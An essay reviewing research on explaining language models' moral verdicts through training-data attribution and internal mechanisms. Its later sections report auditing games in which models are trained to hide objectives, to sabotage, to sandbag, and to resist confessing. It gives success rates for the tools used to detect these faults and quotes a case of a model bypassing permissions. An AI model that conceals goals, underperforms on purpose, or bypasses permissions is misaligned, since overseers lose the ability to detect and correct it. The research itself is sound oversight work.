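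The methods that need less compute did well when the faulty answers resembled the trait, as bad medical advice resembles malice. On the mathematics mistakes, the projection difference became less reliable and the vector filter sometimes failed completely. This makes sense because both methods use the model's hidden states from before fine-tuning, and those states probably don't represent a wrong sum as evil. Training on wrong sums can still push the parameters in a bad direction, but only the gradient methods try to estimate that effect. This failure matters for tracing moral verdicts because the methods that need less compute are most likely to miss causes with no visible moral content, which someone reading the texts would also miss.

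Kowal and colleagues also ran tests on real post-training data from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated, of which 2 to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning the base version of Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they fine-tuned the base model on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest, it again scored 67 on instructions, and its evil score was 0.8. The ranking may not be the main reason so little data was enough, because a small sample of conversations may suffice to teach a model to follow instructions. All of these evil scores are also close to the bottom of a 100-point scale.

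These experiments measure how a model behaves, not the moral verdicts it gives. A model could give malicious advice and still call malice wrong when asked, just as the model trained on the trading charter kept endorsing the charter after it stopped following it. A direction for an evil character therefore cannot be used in place of the component behind the medicine verdict.

### A fault traced to mislabelled preferences

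Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, applied a similar idea to preference training, and their case is closer to a complete debunking account. They studied OLMo 2 7B, which they could retrain because its training record is open. Before preference training, the model almost always refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it complied about 7% of the time when the request included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

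For each training pair, Xiao and Aranguri subtracted the average hidden state for the rejected answer from the average for the preferred answer to get a vector. They made a vector for the behaviour in the same way, subtracting the hidden states for the earlier model's refusals from those for the later model's compliant answers and averaging over 150 prompts. They computed all the hidden states with the earlier model, then ranked the 378,341 pairs by how closely their vectors aligned with the behaviour vector.

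Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the total, and retraining the model reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78%. This beat a gradient method that takes about ten times as much compute. The problem came from an automated pipeline that collected answers from 20 models, had GPT-4o grade them, and in some pairs marked a harmful answer as better than a refusal.

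This result would be a strong reply to anyone who defended the model's compliance as a considered judgment that those requests were acceptable. Retraining confirms that pairs the grader got wrong are a main basis for the compliance. The argument still needs the moral premise that refusing was right, but few people would dispute that for these requests.

The account explains less about the mechanism than about the training data. The behaviour vector includes everything that distinguishes a compliant answer from a refusal, including tone and length, so it doesn't explain why a word limit made the model comply. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers even less mechanistic detail, ranking training texts only by how similar their representations are to that of an output. The paper calls the result a proxy for influence and explicitly doesn't claim that it is causal.

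### Which texts build an attention head?

Chen and colleagues trace a component itself rather than a direction. Their method, mechanistic data attribution, restricts the influence function to the parameters $\theta_c$ that belong to one component:

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_c} L(z)^{\top}\, H_c^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_c} f$$

Here $f$ measures how well the component performs its function on specially made prompts, and $H_c$ is the curvature for those parameters alone. A positive score means giving $z$ more weight should strengthen the component.

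Chen and colleagues tested this on induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. To compute $f$, they repeated blocks of random tokens and measured how much the head's output favoured the correct continuation. They also tested heads that attend to the previous token.

The researchers trained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, following the published recipe. They scored every training sample from the period in which the head formed, roughly a million samples per model, then repeated that period with the top-ranked samples, usually about a tenth of the total, deleted or duplicated. Deleting them delayed or weakened the head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect.

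The top-ranked samples for induction heads were highly repetitive text, such as XML files, mathematical typesetting, database rows and meaningless strings of letters. A person reading the corpus for its content would not have picked them out. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract the patterns and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this artificial text raised the heads' scores by about 10 to 16% in the four models, so the samples' form mattered rather than their subject.

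However, the heads eventually formed with or without the top-ranked samples, and reached similar final strength. In one test, Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the samples during the critical period, and the head's score still rose noticeably. Influential samples were spread evenly through the period, and samples from earlier or later in training worked equally well as replacements. Chen and colleagues conclude that particular samples mainly affect how quickly a head forms, and that its existence is a "collective property" of the training data.

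### What a list of documents can explain

This finding means that a list of influential documents can help explain why a component formed when it did without explaining why the model has one at all. Suppose that a component responding to harm forms in every model trained on a broad sample of human writing. A trace might rank certain novels as most influential, but removing them might only delay the component by a few hundred training steps. It would be misleading to say that the model condemns harm because of those novels, and neither defenders nor critics of its verdicts could base their case mainly on them.

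A better explanation would describe what the novels share with the rest of the corpus. People write about harm in news reports, letters, court records and fiction, and they usually go on to express alarm or blame. Detecting harm helps a model predict these reactions, so training on almost any large sample would favour a component that detects it. Craig's account of knowledge and Williams's account of truthfulness also appeal to general conditions rather than particular events.

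It would also reduce the worry about luck. Srinivasan's critic says that a different education would have produced different beliefs, but here nearly any corpus would have produced the same sensitivity to harm. Human writing as a whole could still be mistaken about something, because every corpus would then share the mistake.

The result for induction heads may not apply to moral verdicts in general, though. Repetition occurs in almost every kind of text, so an induction head improves prediction nearly everywhere. A component that weighs urgent need against property would help with very few texts, and might well not exist without them. Xiao and Aranguri's result shows that particular examples also matter more in post-training, where the datasets are far smaller.

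The method counts only a text's direct effect on the chosen component, so it misses texts that shaped earlier components feeding into it. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head stopped behaving as an induction head after an intervention while others grew stronger, so a change in one head may not change what the model can do. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to OLMo 2 models with up to 7 billion parameters and to a few sparse autoencoder features, but in those cases they inspected the top-ranked texts without retraining the models.

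### Tracing a rule instead of a part

Often nobody knows which component produces a behaviour. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, therefore summarise the behaviour with a simple rule and trace changes in the rule. They studied refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. From 12,288 sparse autoencoder features they kept 75 that were noticeably more active on either harmful or harmless prompts, and fitted a weighted sum of these features to the model's tendency to refuse:

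$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^{\top} Y$$

$X$ contains the activity of each feature on each prompt, $Y$ contains the log-probability that the model begins its reply with "I can't", and $W$ contains the 75 weights. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the weights from becoming too large. Habibi and colleagues then took one small training step on each of 200 example conversations, measured how $X$ and $Y$ changed, and calculated the resulting change in $W$.

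A weight can change because the refusal scores change or because the feature activities change. Suppose there is only one feature, $\lambda$ is zero, and the feature has activities of 1 and 2 on two prompts whose refusal scores are also 1 and 2. The weight is $(1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2)/(1^2 + 2^2) = 1$. If training raises both refusal scores by 10% and leaves the activities unchanged, the weight rises to 1.1. If training instead doubles the activities and leaves the refusal scores unchanged, the weight falls to 0.5. Separating the two causes is useful because the weight can change even when the model's behaviour does not.

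A training example may influence a model's judgments well beyond the example's subject. In one training conversation, the assistant refuses to write a story about murdering a warthog. A training step on this conversation strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes, as one would expect. It also strengthened the link between refusal and features about religious and ethnic groups, and pushed a feature for copyright permissions towards compliance.

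However, the rule describes the model poorly, so tracing training influence to it can be accurate and still miss most of what decides a refusal. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the rule predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common outcome would have achieved 68.0%. It did better relative to guessing on a balanced set of harmful prompts, at 63.9% against 50%. The meaning of the weights is also uncertain, since the largest positive weight in one of the rules belongs to a feature that is more active when the model complies.

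Habibi and colleagues also removed conversations that seemed to mainly affect the wrong features, then fine-tuned the model again. The first score in the table is based on the probability of "I can't" on 5,000 prompts. The second is based on another model's judgment of replies of at most 30 tokens to 200 prompts.

| Fine-tuning data | Probability score | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.812 | 0.850 |
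| All 200 conversations | 0.843 | 0.795 |
| Without those removed by a numerical rule | 0.842 | 0.800 |
| Without those removed after human review | 0.867 | 0.840 |

Fine-tuning on the human-reviewed set raised judged accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over fine-tuning on the full set, a difference of nine of the 200 prompts, but the model still did slightly worse than with no fine-tuning. Each condition had only one training run, and the study did not test removing the same number of conversations at random. Habibi and colleagues therefore call the result preliminary.

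### How a combined study of the medicine verdict could run

No published study appears to have traced a moral verdict through a model component to the training texts behind it and then checked the result by retraining. The mechanistic studies of morality that Liga and colleagues review locate neurons, features or directions and often intervene on them, but the review doesn't describe any study as tracing these components back to the training data. Existing methods could still be combined to do this, as follows.

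1. Choose a model with public training data and intermediate versions, such as Olmo 3. Measure $S$ for the medicine sentence and for many variants of it, including some without the word "morally".
2. Look for a component that distinguishes stealing medicine *for* a dying child from stealing it *from* one. Patching could identify an attention head. Candidate directions are also available. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains classifiers for six moral foundations at each of 16 layers, which gives 96 directions per model.
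3. Remove the component and check that $S$ falls substantially, by more than it does after removing random components. Then test the component on easy cases to find out what it responds to.
4. Trace the difference between its responses to the two sentences, $c = v \cdot h_{\text{for}} - v \cdot h_{\text{from}}$ . Repeat the trace with a method from another family, because Schoenegger and Roth warn that a single approach may give an incomplete picture.
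5. Have readers who don't know the scores sort the top-ranked texts, mixed with random ones, by the reasons they give and the situations they describe.
6. Write down the predicted effects. Then retrain several times without the top-ranked texts, and several times without an equal number of random texts on similar subjects.

Full pretraining would be too expensive to repeat, so a first study would probably cover post-training, or a short stretch of pretraining in a small model. Researchers would also have to find the component again in each retrained model, because the same property may correspond to a different direction, or a different attention head may perform the same function.

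The last step should measure both the component and the verdict, because the texts may affect the verdict by several routes. To a first approximation, the part of the change that passes through the component is

$$\Delta S_c \approx \frac{\partial S}{\partial c}\, \Delta c$$

Suppose that steering the original model shows $S$ rising by 0.05 for each unit of $c$, and that retraining without the chosen texts lowers $c$ from 6 to 4. The component then accounts for a fall of about 0.10. If $S$ has actually fallen from 0.40 to 0.15, the remaining 0.15 came by some other route. The possible results would have quite different meanings:

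| Component | Verdict | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens | Changes | The texts probably support the verdict at least partly through this component |
| Weakens | Stays the same | The model has another way of reaching the verdict |
| Stays the same | Changes | The texts act by a different route |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The trace is wrong, or other texts supply the same lesson |

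Even the first result would not settle whether the verdict is right. The account would give the verdict some support if the texts were careful discussions of emergencies and the component responded to the child's danger and to whether the owner could replace the medicine. It would count against the verdict if the texts were mostly advertisements that use sick children to win sympathy and the component responded to little more than the word "child".

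### When the chosen feature detects a word

The greatest danger is choosing the wrong component. Liga and colleagues found that features which seemed to distinguish moral prompts were mostly detectors of the word "morally". If a researcher traced the activity of one of these features on the medicine sentence, the most influential texts would probably be those that use the word, such as philosophy essays, sermons and newspaper columns. Nobody has run this experiment, but the inference follows from the method, because an influence function finds whatever strengthens the chosen feature, regardless of how the researcher has labelled it.

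The resulting list would look credible, and a developer could report in good faith that the model's approval of the theft came from moral philosophy texts. Retraining might seem to confirm this, since removing those texts would weaken the feature and could change how the model completes sentences ending in "morally". But in prompts without the word, the model could still prefer stealing *for* the child to stealing *from* the child just as strongly. The study therefore needs such prompts from the start. It also helps to trace the contrast between the two sentences, because both contain "morally" and a detector of the word would respond to them almost equally.

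Choosing a better feature is difficult. Liga and colleagues also selected features that separate moral pairs from pairs about manners, prudence and other norms, and these responded more to content. But some were features for words such as "stealing" and "child", a few were for abstract ideas such as injustice, and many were for punctuation and function words. A trace through the feature for "stealing" would presumably return texts about every kind of theft, whatever the writer's view of it.

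The ten attention heads that contribute most to the models' verdicts raise the opposite problem, because they also contribute to judgments about etiquette, forgotten tents and lost raffles. A trace through them would probably return evaluative writing of all kinds, including product reviews and travel advice. That might correctly explain how the model learned to tell good from bad, but not why it puts the child's need above the owner's property. In four Llama models, Liga and colleagues found small groups of neurons that were more specific to moral judgment. Removing them left other judgments almost unchanged, but it weakened moral verdicts by only 5 to 9%, too little for these neurons to be the main basis of those verdicts.

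## What does each explanation cost, and which gives better grounds for trust?

A hospital that wants a model to advise patients' families can't retrain it and usually can't inspect its parameters. The developer can do both, but has a stake in what the explanation shows. Cost and access therefore limit both who can produce an explanation and who can check it.

### Computation, access and labour

Checking a data explanation can take vastly more computation than checking a mechanistic one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running a trained model takes about two. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion tokens of text, one pretraining run takes about

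$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.9 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. Suppose a researcher patches each of the model's 1,024 attention heads on 100 pairs of ten-token prompts. That takes about

$$2 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times 10 \times 1{,}024 \times 100 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{16}$$

operations, so she could do it roughly 17 million times for the price of one pretraining run. Repeating a post-training stage of 100 million tokens would take about $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which is some 300 times as much as the patching but far less than pretraining.

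Ranking texts without retraining also takes a lot of compute if it covers the whole corpus. Training consists mostly of computing gradients, so computing the gradient of every pretraining text once takes about as much compute as pretraining. A researcher can store compressed gradients and reuse them for later verdicts, or score only a shortlist. But a shortlist of texts about theft and medicine would miss any influence from a file of insecure code.

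| Cost | Training data | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The training texts or ratings, ideally in order, and the parameters | The parameters, and prompts that isolate one property |
| Computing the explanation | About 19 minutes per 1,000 fine-tuning examples with influence functions, in Kowal and colleagues' test | About $10^{16}$ operations for the patching above, and much more if someone must first train a sparse autoencoder |
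| Checking it | Retraining without the chosen texts | Rerunning the prompts with the component removed or altered |
| Human labour | Reading the top-ranked texts and judging the reasons in them | Writing and rating prompts, and labelling features |
| Largest models in the checks described so far | 8 billion parameters for fine-tuning, 160 million for pretraining | 70 billion parameters for steering, 14 billion for removing heads |

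Developers can do everything in the table. Outside researchers can do so only for fully open models such as Olmo 3, though they can fine-tune any model with public parameters on their own data. A customer of an online service can do little more than vary the prompt. Auditors can do only what the developer allows. A developer could, without publishing anything, let them search a training set or run experiments on its own computers.

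Labour is harder to estimate. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to examine five models, and skipped sparse autoencoders because training one for each model would have taken too long. Automated labelling of features saves time but makes mistakes. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, found that a standard tool's descriptions failed 38% of the time. Human specialists who wrote their own descriptions scored 58%, compared with 82 to 84% for the automated methods. The low human score may reflect faulty scoring as much as poor work by the specialists, so it is somewhat unclear what counts as a good label.

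### Predicting verdicts on new cases

Whether either explanation is worth the effort depends on what someone needs to trust. A family asking for advice needs to trust the model's judgment on a case that is new to it. A regulator may care more about whether an audit would find faults that don't appear in ordinary use. The hospital's board may also want to know that no interested party secretly shaped the model's values.

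The family's need seems to favour a mechanistic explanation. If researchers know which properties of a case the model responds to, they should be able to predict what it will do when those properties change. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanatory tools by this standard. A language model searched another model's answers for unexpected behaviour, such as an odd coding mistake. For each behaviour, an automated investigator edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.

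Karvonen and colleagues then showed a third model the original transcript and one proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also use a tool that reads the target model's hidden states. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two described the hidden states in ordinary language. They chose these tools because each had helped in earlier audits. No predictor with a tool did better than one that only read the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predictor.

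The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. In the medicine case, such a tool might report that the model was representing a child in danger and a sympathetic judgment. Anyone could guess that much from the sentence and the answer, and we still wouldn't know whether the danger caused the approval.

The result doesn't extend to patching or ablation, which test for a causal link directly by altering the computation. Most of the behaviours were simple, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools may work better on more sophisticated ones, which may have clearer internal representations. They add that the tools' failure on behaviours whose causes can be checked is not encouraging.

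Anyone who can run a model can find out its verdict on an edited prompt by submitting that prompt. If someone can write a case down and assess the verdict, running the model is easier and more certain than relying on any explanation. Knowing the mechanism is most valuable when people can get the verdict but can't tell whether it is right, as with harm spread over several decades.

The best argument for training data as grounds for trust is that it shows which kinds of case shaped the model's rule. Suppose researchers establish that a model approves of taking medicine when it represents the owner as able to replace what was taken. If nearly all the relevant training texts concern pharmacies, that representation may work poorly when the owner is another patient with a small supply. Researchers who know the mechanism know what to test, and the texts can help them find the cases where the model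 is most likely to fail. The data alone would be a weaker guide, since models can learn different rules from identical texts.

### Finding a hidden fault

The most direct comparisons of explanatory tools come from auditing games, in which one group trains a fault into a model and another tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one with a model that had learned to seek high scores from the training process in unintended ways, and to conceal this. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective.

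People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built an AI agent that could play it repeatedly. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Within a single run, it tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When another agent pooled the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42%.

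Both the interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were key to winning the game. This is the best available evidence for combining the two kinds of explanation, and they plausibly help in different ways. A feature can suggest what to look for, and a training text can state openly what the model has learned to conceal. However, the data search was much simpler than attribution, since it found texts on a subject without estimating whether they had influenced the model. Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

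Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of faults. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Half learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger form of that training. An investigating agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

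| What the agent could use | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and summaries of an automated set of test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, and many varied openings for the model's own reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, and samples of what the model expects users to write | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

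The last three tools need no access to hidden states. They work by getting the model to write outside its usual assistant role, and a second model supplies the variety. The five tools that read or altered hidden states helped only on the easiest group, the models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

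These tools could still supply a useful clue. On one easy model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, because it showed features about regulation and criticism of government. But with two of the tools that only prompt the model, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16. Elsewhere, it followed false leads or failed to turn a good clue into the right hypothesis. Steering towards honesty made some models admit to faults they didn't have. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence, so the results partly depend on the agent's skill.

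One of the 14 behaviours was a moral value. The model cared strongly about animals and withheld information from users who might harm them. Chat alone was enough to find this in 60 of 64 runs, far above the average for the other behaviours. A value that regularly affects what a model tells people may be easy to find by asking about the right subject, but one that shows up only in rare conflicts, or only with certain users, is harder to find.

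The study can't settle the comparison between data and mechanism, because none of its tools searched the training data. It also included no faultless models, so it didn't measure how often audits raise false alarms. Taylor and colleagues included harmless models in their game about models that deliberately underperform in tests. Their auditors judged only one of five models correctly, or two of five when the auditors could also train the models.

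A simple calculation shows how much reassurance a clean audit gives. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If it would detect 58% of faults, the chance that a model has a fault after passing is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.42}{0.10 \times 0.42 + 0.90} \approx 4.5\%$$

On the hardest group in Sheshadri and colleagues' study, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, if a model had a 10% chance of having a fault, an audit that found nothing would lower that chance only to 8%. Faults that arise by accident could be harder or easier to find than planted ones, so nobody knows how well these figures apply to a model in ordinary use.

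### Values from a legitimate source

Suppose a group campaigning for cheaper medicines secretly gets thousands of sympathetic stories about stolen medicine into a model's fine-tuning data. The model's verdict on the dying child may be right, and careful tests may find nothing wrong with its other verdicts. A user could still object that the group had used the model to influence her without her knowledge.

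Training data is the better evidence here, because different training histories can produce the same parameters. But even a correct ranking of texts by influence isn't enough without knowing who supplied the texts, who paid for them, and what instructions the raters received. Companies could keep records of this far more cheaply than they could compute influence scores. A hospital could learn from these records, for example, that a campaign group had supplied 5,000 stories, which it couldn't learn from any analysis of hidden states.

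Records alone wouldn't show whether the stories made any difference. There might have been too few to matter, or the developer might have removed their effect in later training. Retraining the model without the stories would show whether they affected the verdict as a whole. If that is too expensive, researchers could get weaker evidence by checking whether the stories strengthened a component that the finished model uses when it approves of the theft.

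People without access to the training data can sometimes recover part of it from the model. One of the behaviours in Sheshadri and colleagues' study was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that use hidden states helped. When the agent had the model write what a user might say, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training conversations had included such users. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two models with weaker training against confession. This indirect data evidence can reveal that a group of users received special attention in training, but not who arranged that or why.

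### What Anthropic does before a release

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic carried out what it calls an alignment audit to look for hidden goals, flattery and other tendencies. It reported that such audits take a lot of researchers' time, which was one reason it built auditing agents. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's test of its auditing methods on models with a known fault. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the test covers only the easier part of the problem.

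The results of such audits appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models' tests. Karvonen and colleagues, a team of four that includes three Anthropic employees, write that in these reports the company frequently uses tools that read hidden states. They give the example "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This claim reassures a reader only if it implies that the model wouldn't have bypassed the permissions had it not viewed doing so as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that such causal claims are only "suggestive evidence" when they rest on tool outputs.

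They also point out that most of the case studies in system cards don't report what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone, so a reader can't tell how much the tool added. They still think the tools are valuable, because nothing else gives evidence about internal states, and they note that tools may do better when an auditor consults them about an unusually specific or surprising output. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result so unfavourable to its own practice. Given that result, a statement in a system card about what a model believed deserves less weight than a measured change in behaviour after an intervention.

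### Testing the judgments instead

If explanations take this many resources and are still this uncertain, it may be better instead to test how well a model judges and reasons. These tests only require asking the model questions, so outsiders can run them even when its data and parameters are secret. Snoswell and colleagues defend this approach but think researchers have mostly used the wrong tests.

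Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, published from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, usually other people's verdicts. The reviewers object that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, so there is often no single answer to match. Nearly all the papers also gave the models descriptions in which someone had already picked out the relevant facts. A family asking about stolen medicine might instead send several pages about work, debts and a quarrel with a pharmacist. A competent adviser has to notice which details matter, and should ask about anything important that is missing. Only three papers tested whether a model could identify when more information was needed.

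They propose looking for what people expect of one another in a society with many moral views, rather than for a correct answer. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. This has an advantage over vindicating a verdict by its causes, because someone can recognise an acceptable range without settling exactly how a child's need compares with an owner's property.

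Consistency is the easiest of these to test. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who had reworded thousands of conflicts from Reddit, also varied how they asked for the verdict. On 100 posts in their original wording, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of four models' verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Repeating the original request changed about 8%.

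In a wider sample of 1,200 original and altered posts, the models blamed the writer in 38.2% of cases when asked for a verdict first. When they received the post with no instructions, they blamed the writer in 9.2% of cases, and many replies offered practical advice and blamed nobody. Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the way of asking changed. Checking its own conclusion didn't seem to make a model's verdict more stable. Verdicts agreed less on posts where the written reasoning contained such checks, probably because the hardest posts caused both the checking and the disagreement.

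These figures overstate how often the verdict on a typical post would change, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave equal weight to four types of verdict. More than half of ordinary verdicts blame only the other party, and those are by far the most stable. Still, the experiment gives a user good reason to doubt a close verdict that depends on whether the model explains itself first. She can repeat the experiment in a few minutes without knowing why the verdict changes.

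Behavioural tests can be too narrow, however. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave five models a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it. They compared the models' answers with those of people who had read the same story. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average ratings changed as follows when the doctor reported the fraud:

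| Rating of the doctor | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanting to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Both people and the models rated the doctor's character higher when the doctor reported fraud. But people didn't think the doctor who reported it was any keener to help others, and they suspected more hostility towards colleagues. The models rated that doctor as more generous and, in most cases, as little or no more hostile. In four of the five models, ratings of hostility were also less closely related to ratings of character than they were for people. A test that compared only the ratings of character would not have shown these differences.

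The difference could matter in practice. If a user says that a nurse has reported her for taking medicine, a model with this tendency may assume that the nurse meant well. But Wu and Dreher found the difference by asking more questions, so their result supports better behavioural tests as much as it supports looking inside the model. They say that their ratings are not evidence of internal computation. People and models each rated motive and character together, so they may not have worked out the motive before judging the character.

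Testing behaviour is not enough to assess justification. Snoswell and colleagues want a model's stated reasons to be the ones that ground its verdict, and they found no paper among the 69 that had tested this. A reader can judge whether an argument about the child's need is good, but learning whether it led to the verdict requires altering the written reasoning or the computation and seeing whether the answer changes. So even on the view that reasoning matters most, one requirement for a trustworthy model concerns what causes its verdicts.

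### Confidence that an explanation hasn't earned

A good explanation should shift people's reliance on a model in the right direction, but people may not respond to explanations that carefully. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 after someone else offers $300. The participants answered, received advice they believed came from an AI, and answered again.

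In one experiment with 663 people, the advice always favoured the selfish option. Some participants received sensible reasons for it, some received only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma, and some received absurd reasons, such as that laptops might resent a low price. The bare recommendation moved answers towards selfishness by a modest amount, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Sensible reasons moved them no further, although people rated the adviser that gave them as more trustworthy. Absurd reasons made people less selfish than before. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this, so it needs repeating.

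In another experiment by Landes and colleagues, people rated an adviser lower after it did poorly on earlier questions, but they found its next advice no less persuasive. The researchers suggest that people check advice for obvious nonsense and then defer to it if it "seems good enough".

None of the participants saw a list of influential texts or a diagram of a circuit. But most people are much less able to assess either of these than to assess an argument about a laptop. If a developer announced that its model had learned about emergencies from textbooks of medical ethics, the claim would easily pass a check for obvious nonsense. It might raise users' trust without helping them tell good verdicts from bad ones.

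An explanation should raise confidence in a verdict only to the extent that it is more likely when the verdict is well founded than when it isn't. Suppose someone thinks a verdict has a 50% chance of being well founded. A developer could find respectable texts among the top-ranked training texts for 90% of well-founded verdicts and 80% of the others. Seeing such texts should raise her confidence only to 53%. If it rises to 80%, most of that increase is unjustified. Now suppose the developer predicts which verdicts will change after retraining without those texts, and such predictions succeed for 80% of well-founded verdicts and 20% of the others. A successful prediction would justify raising her confidence from 50% to 80%.

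The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the comparison Karvonen and colleagues recommend for system cards should apply to both kinds of explanation. A data trace should predict the effects of retraining better than a list of texts chosen by subject does. A claim about a mechanism should predict new verdicts better than a careful reader of the transcript can. An explanation that does no better may still be true, but it is not a reason to trust the model more.

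The same findings on deference suggest that warnings may be more useful to ordinary users than reassurance. Sensible reasons didn't make the advice more persuasive, but plainly bad ones made people reconsider. A user can understand a warning that a verdict reverses when "theft" is changed to "taking", and she can check it herself. She can't do either with a statement that the model has a feature for the protection of children, and that statement may make her trust the model more.
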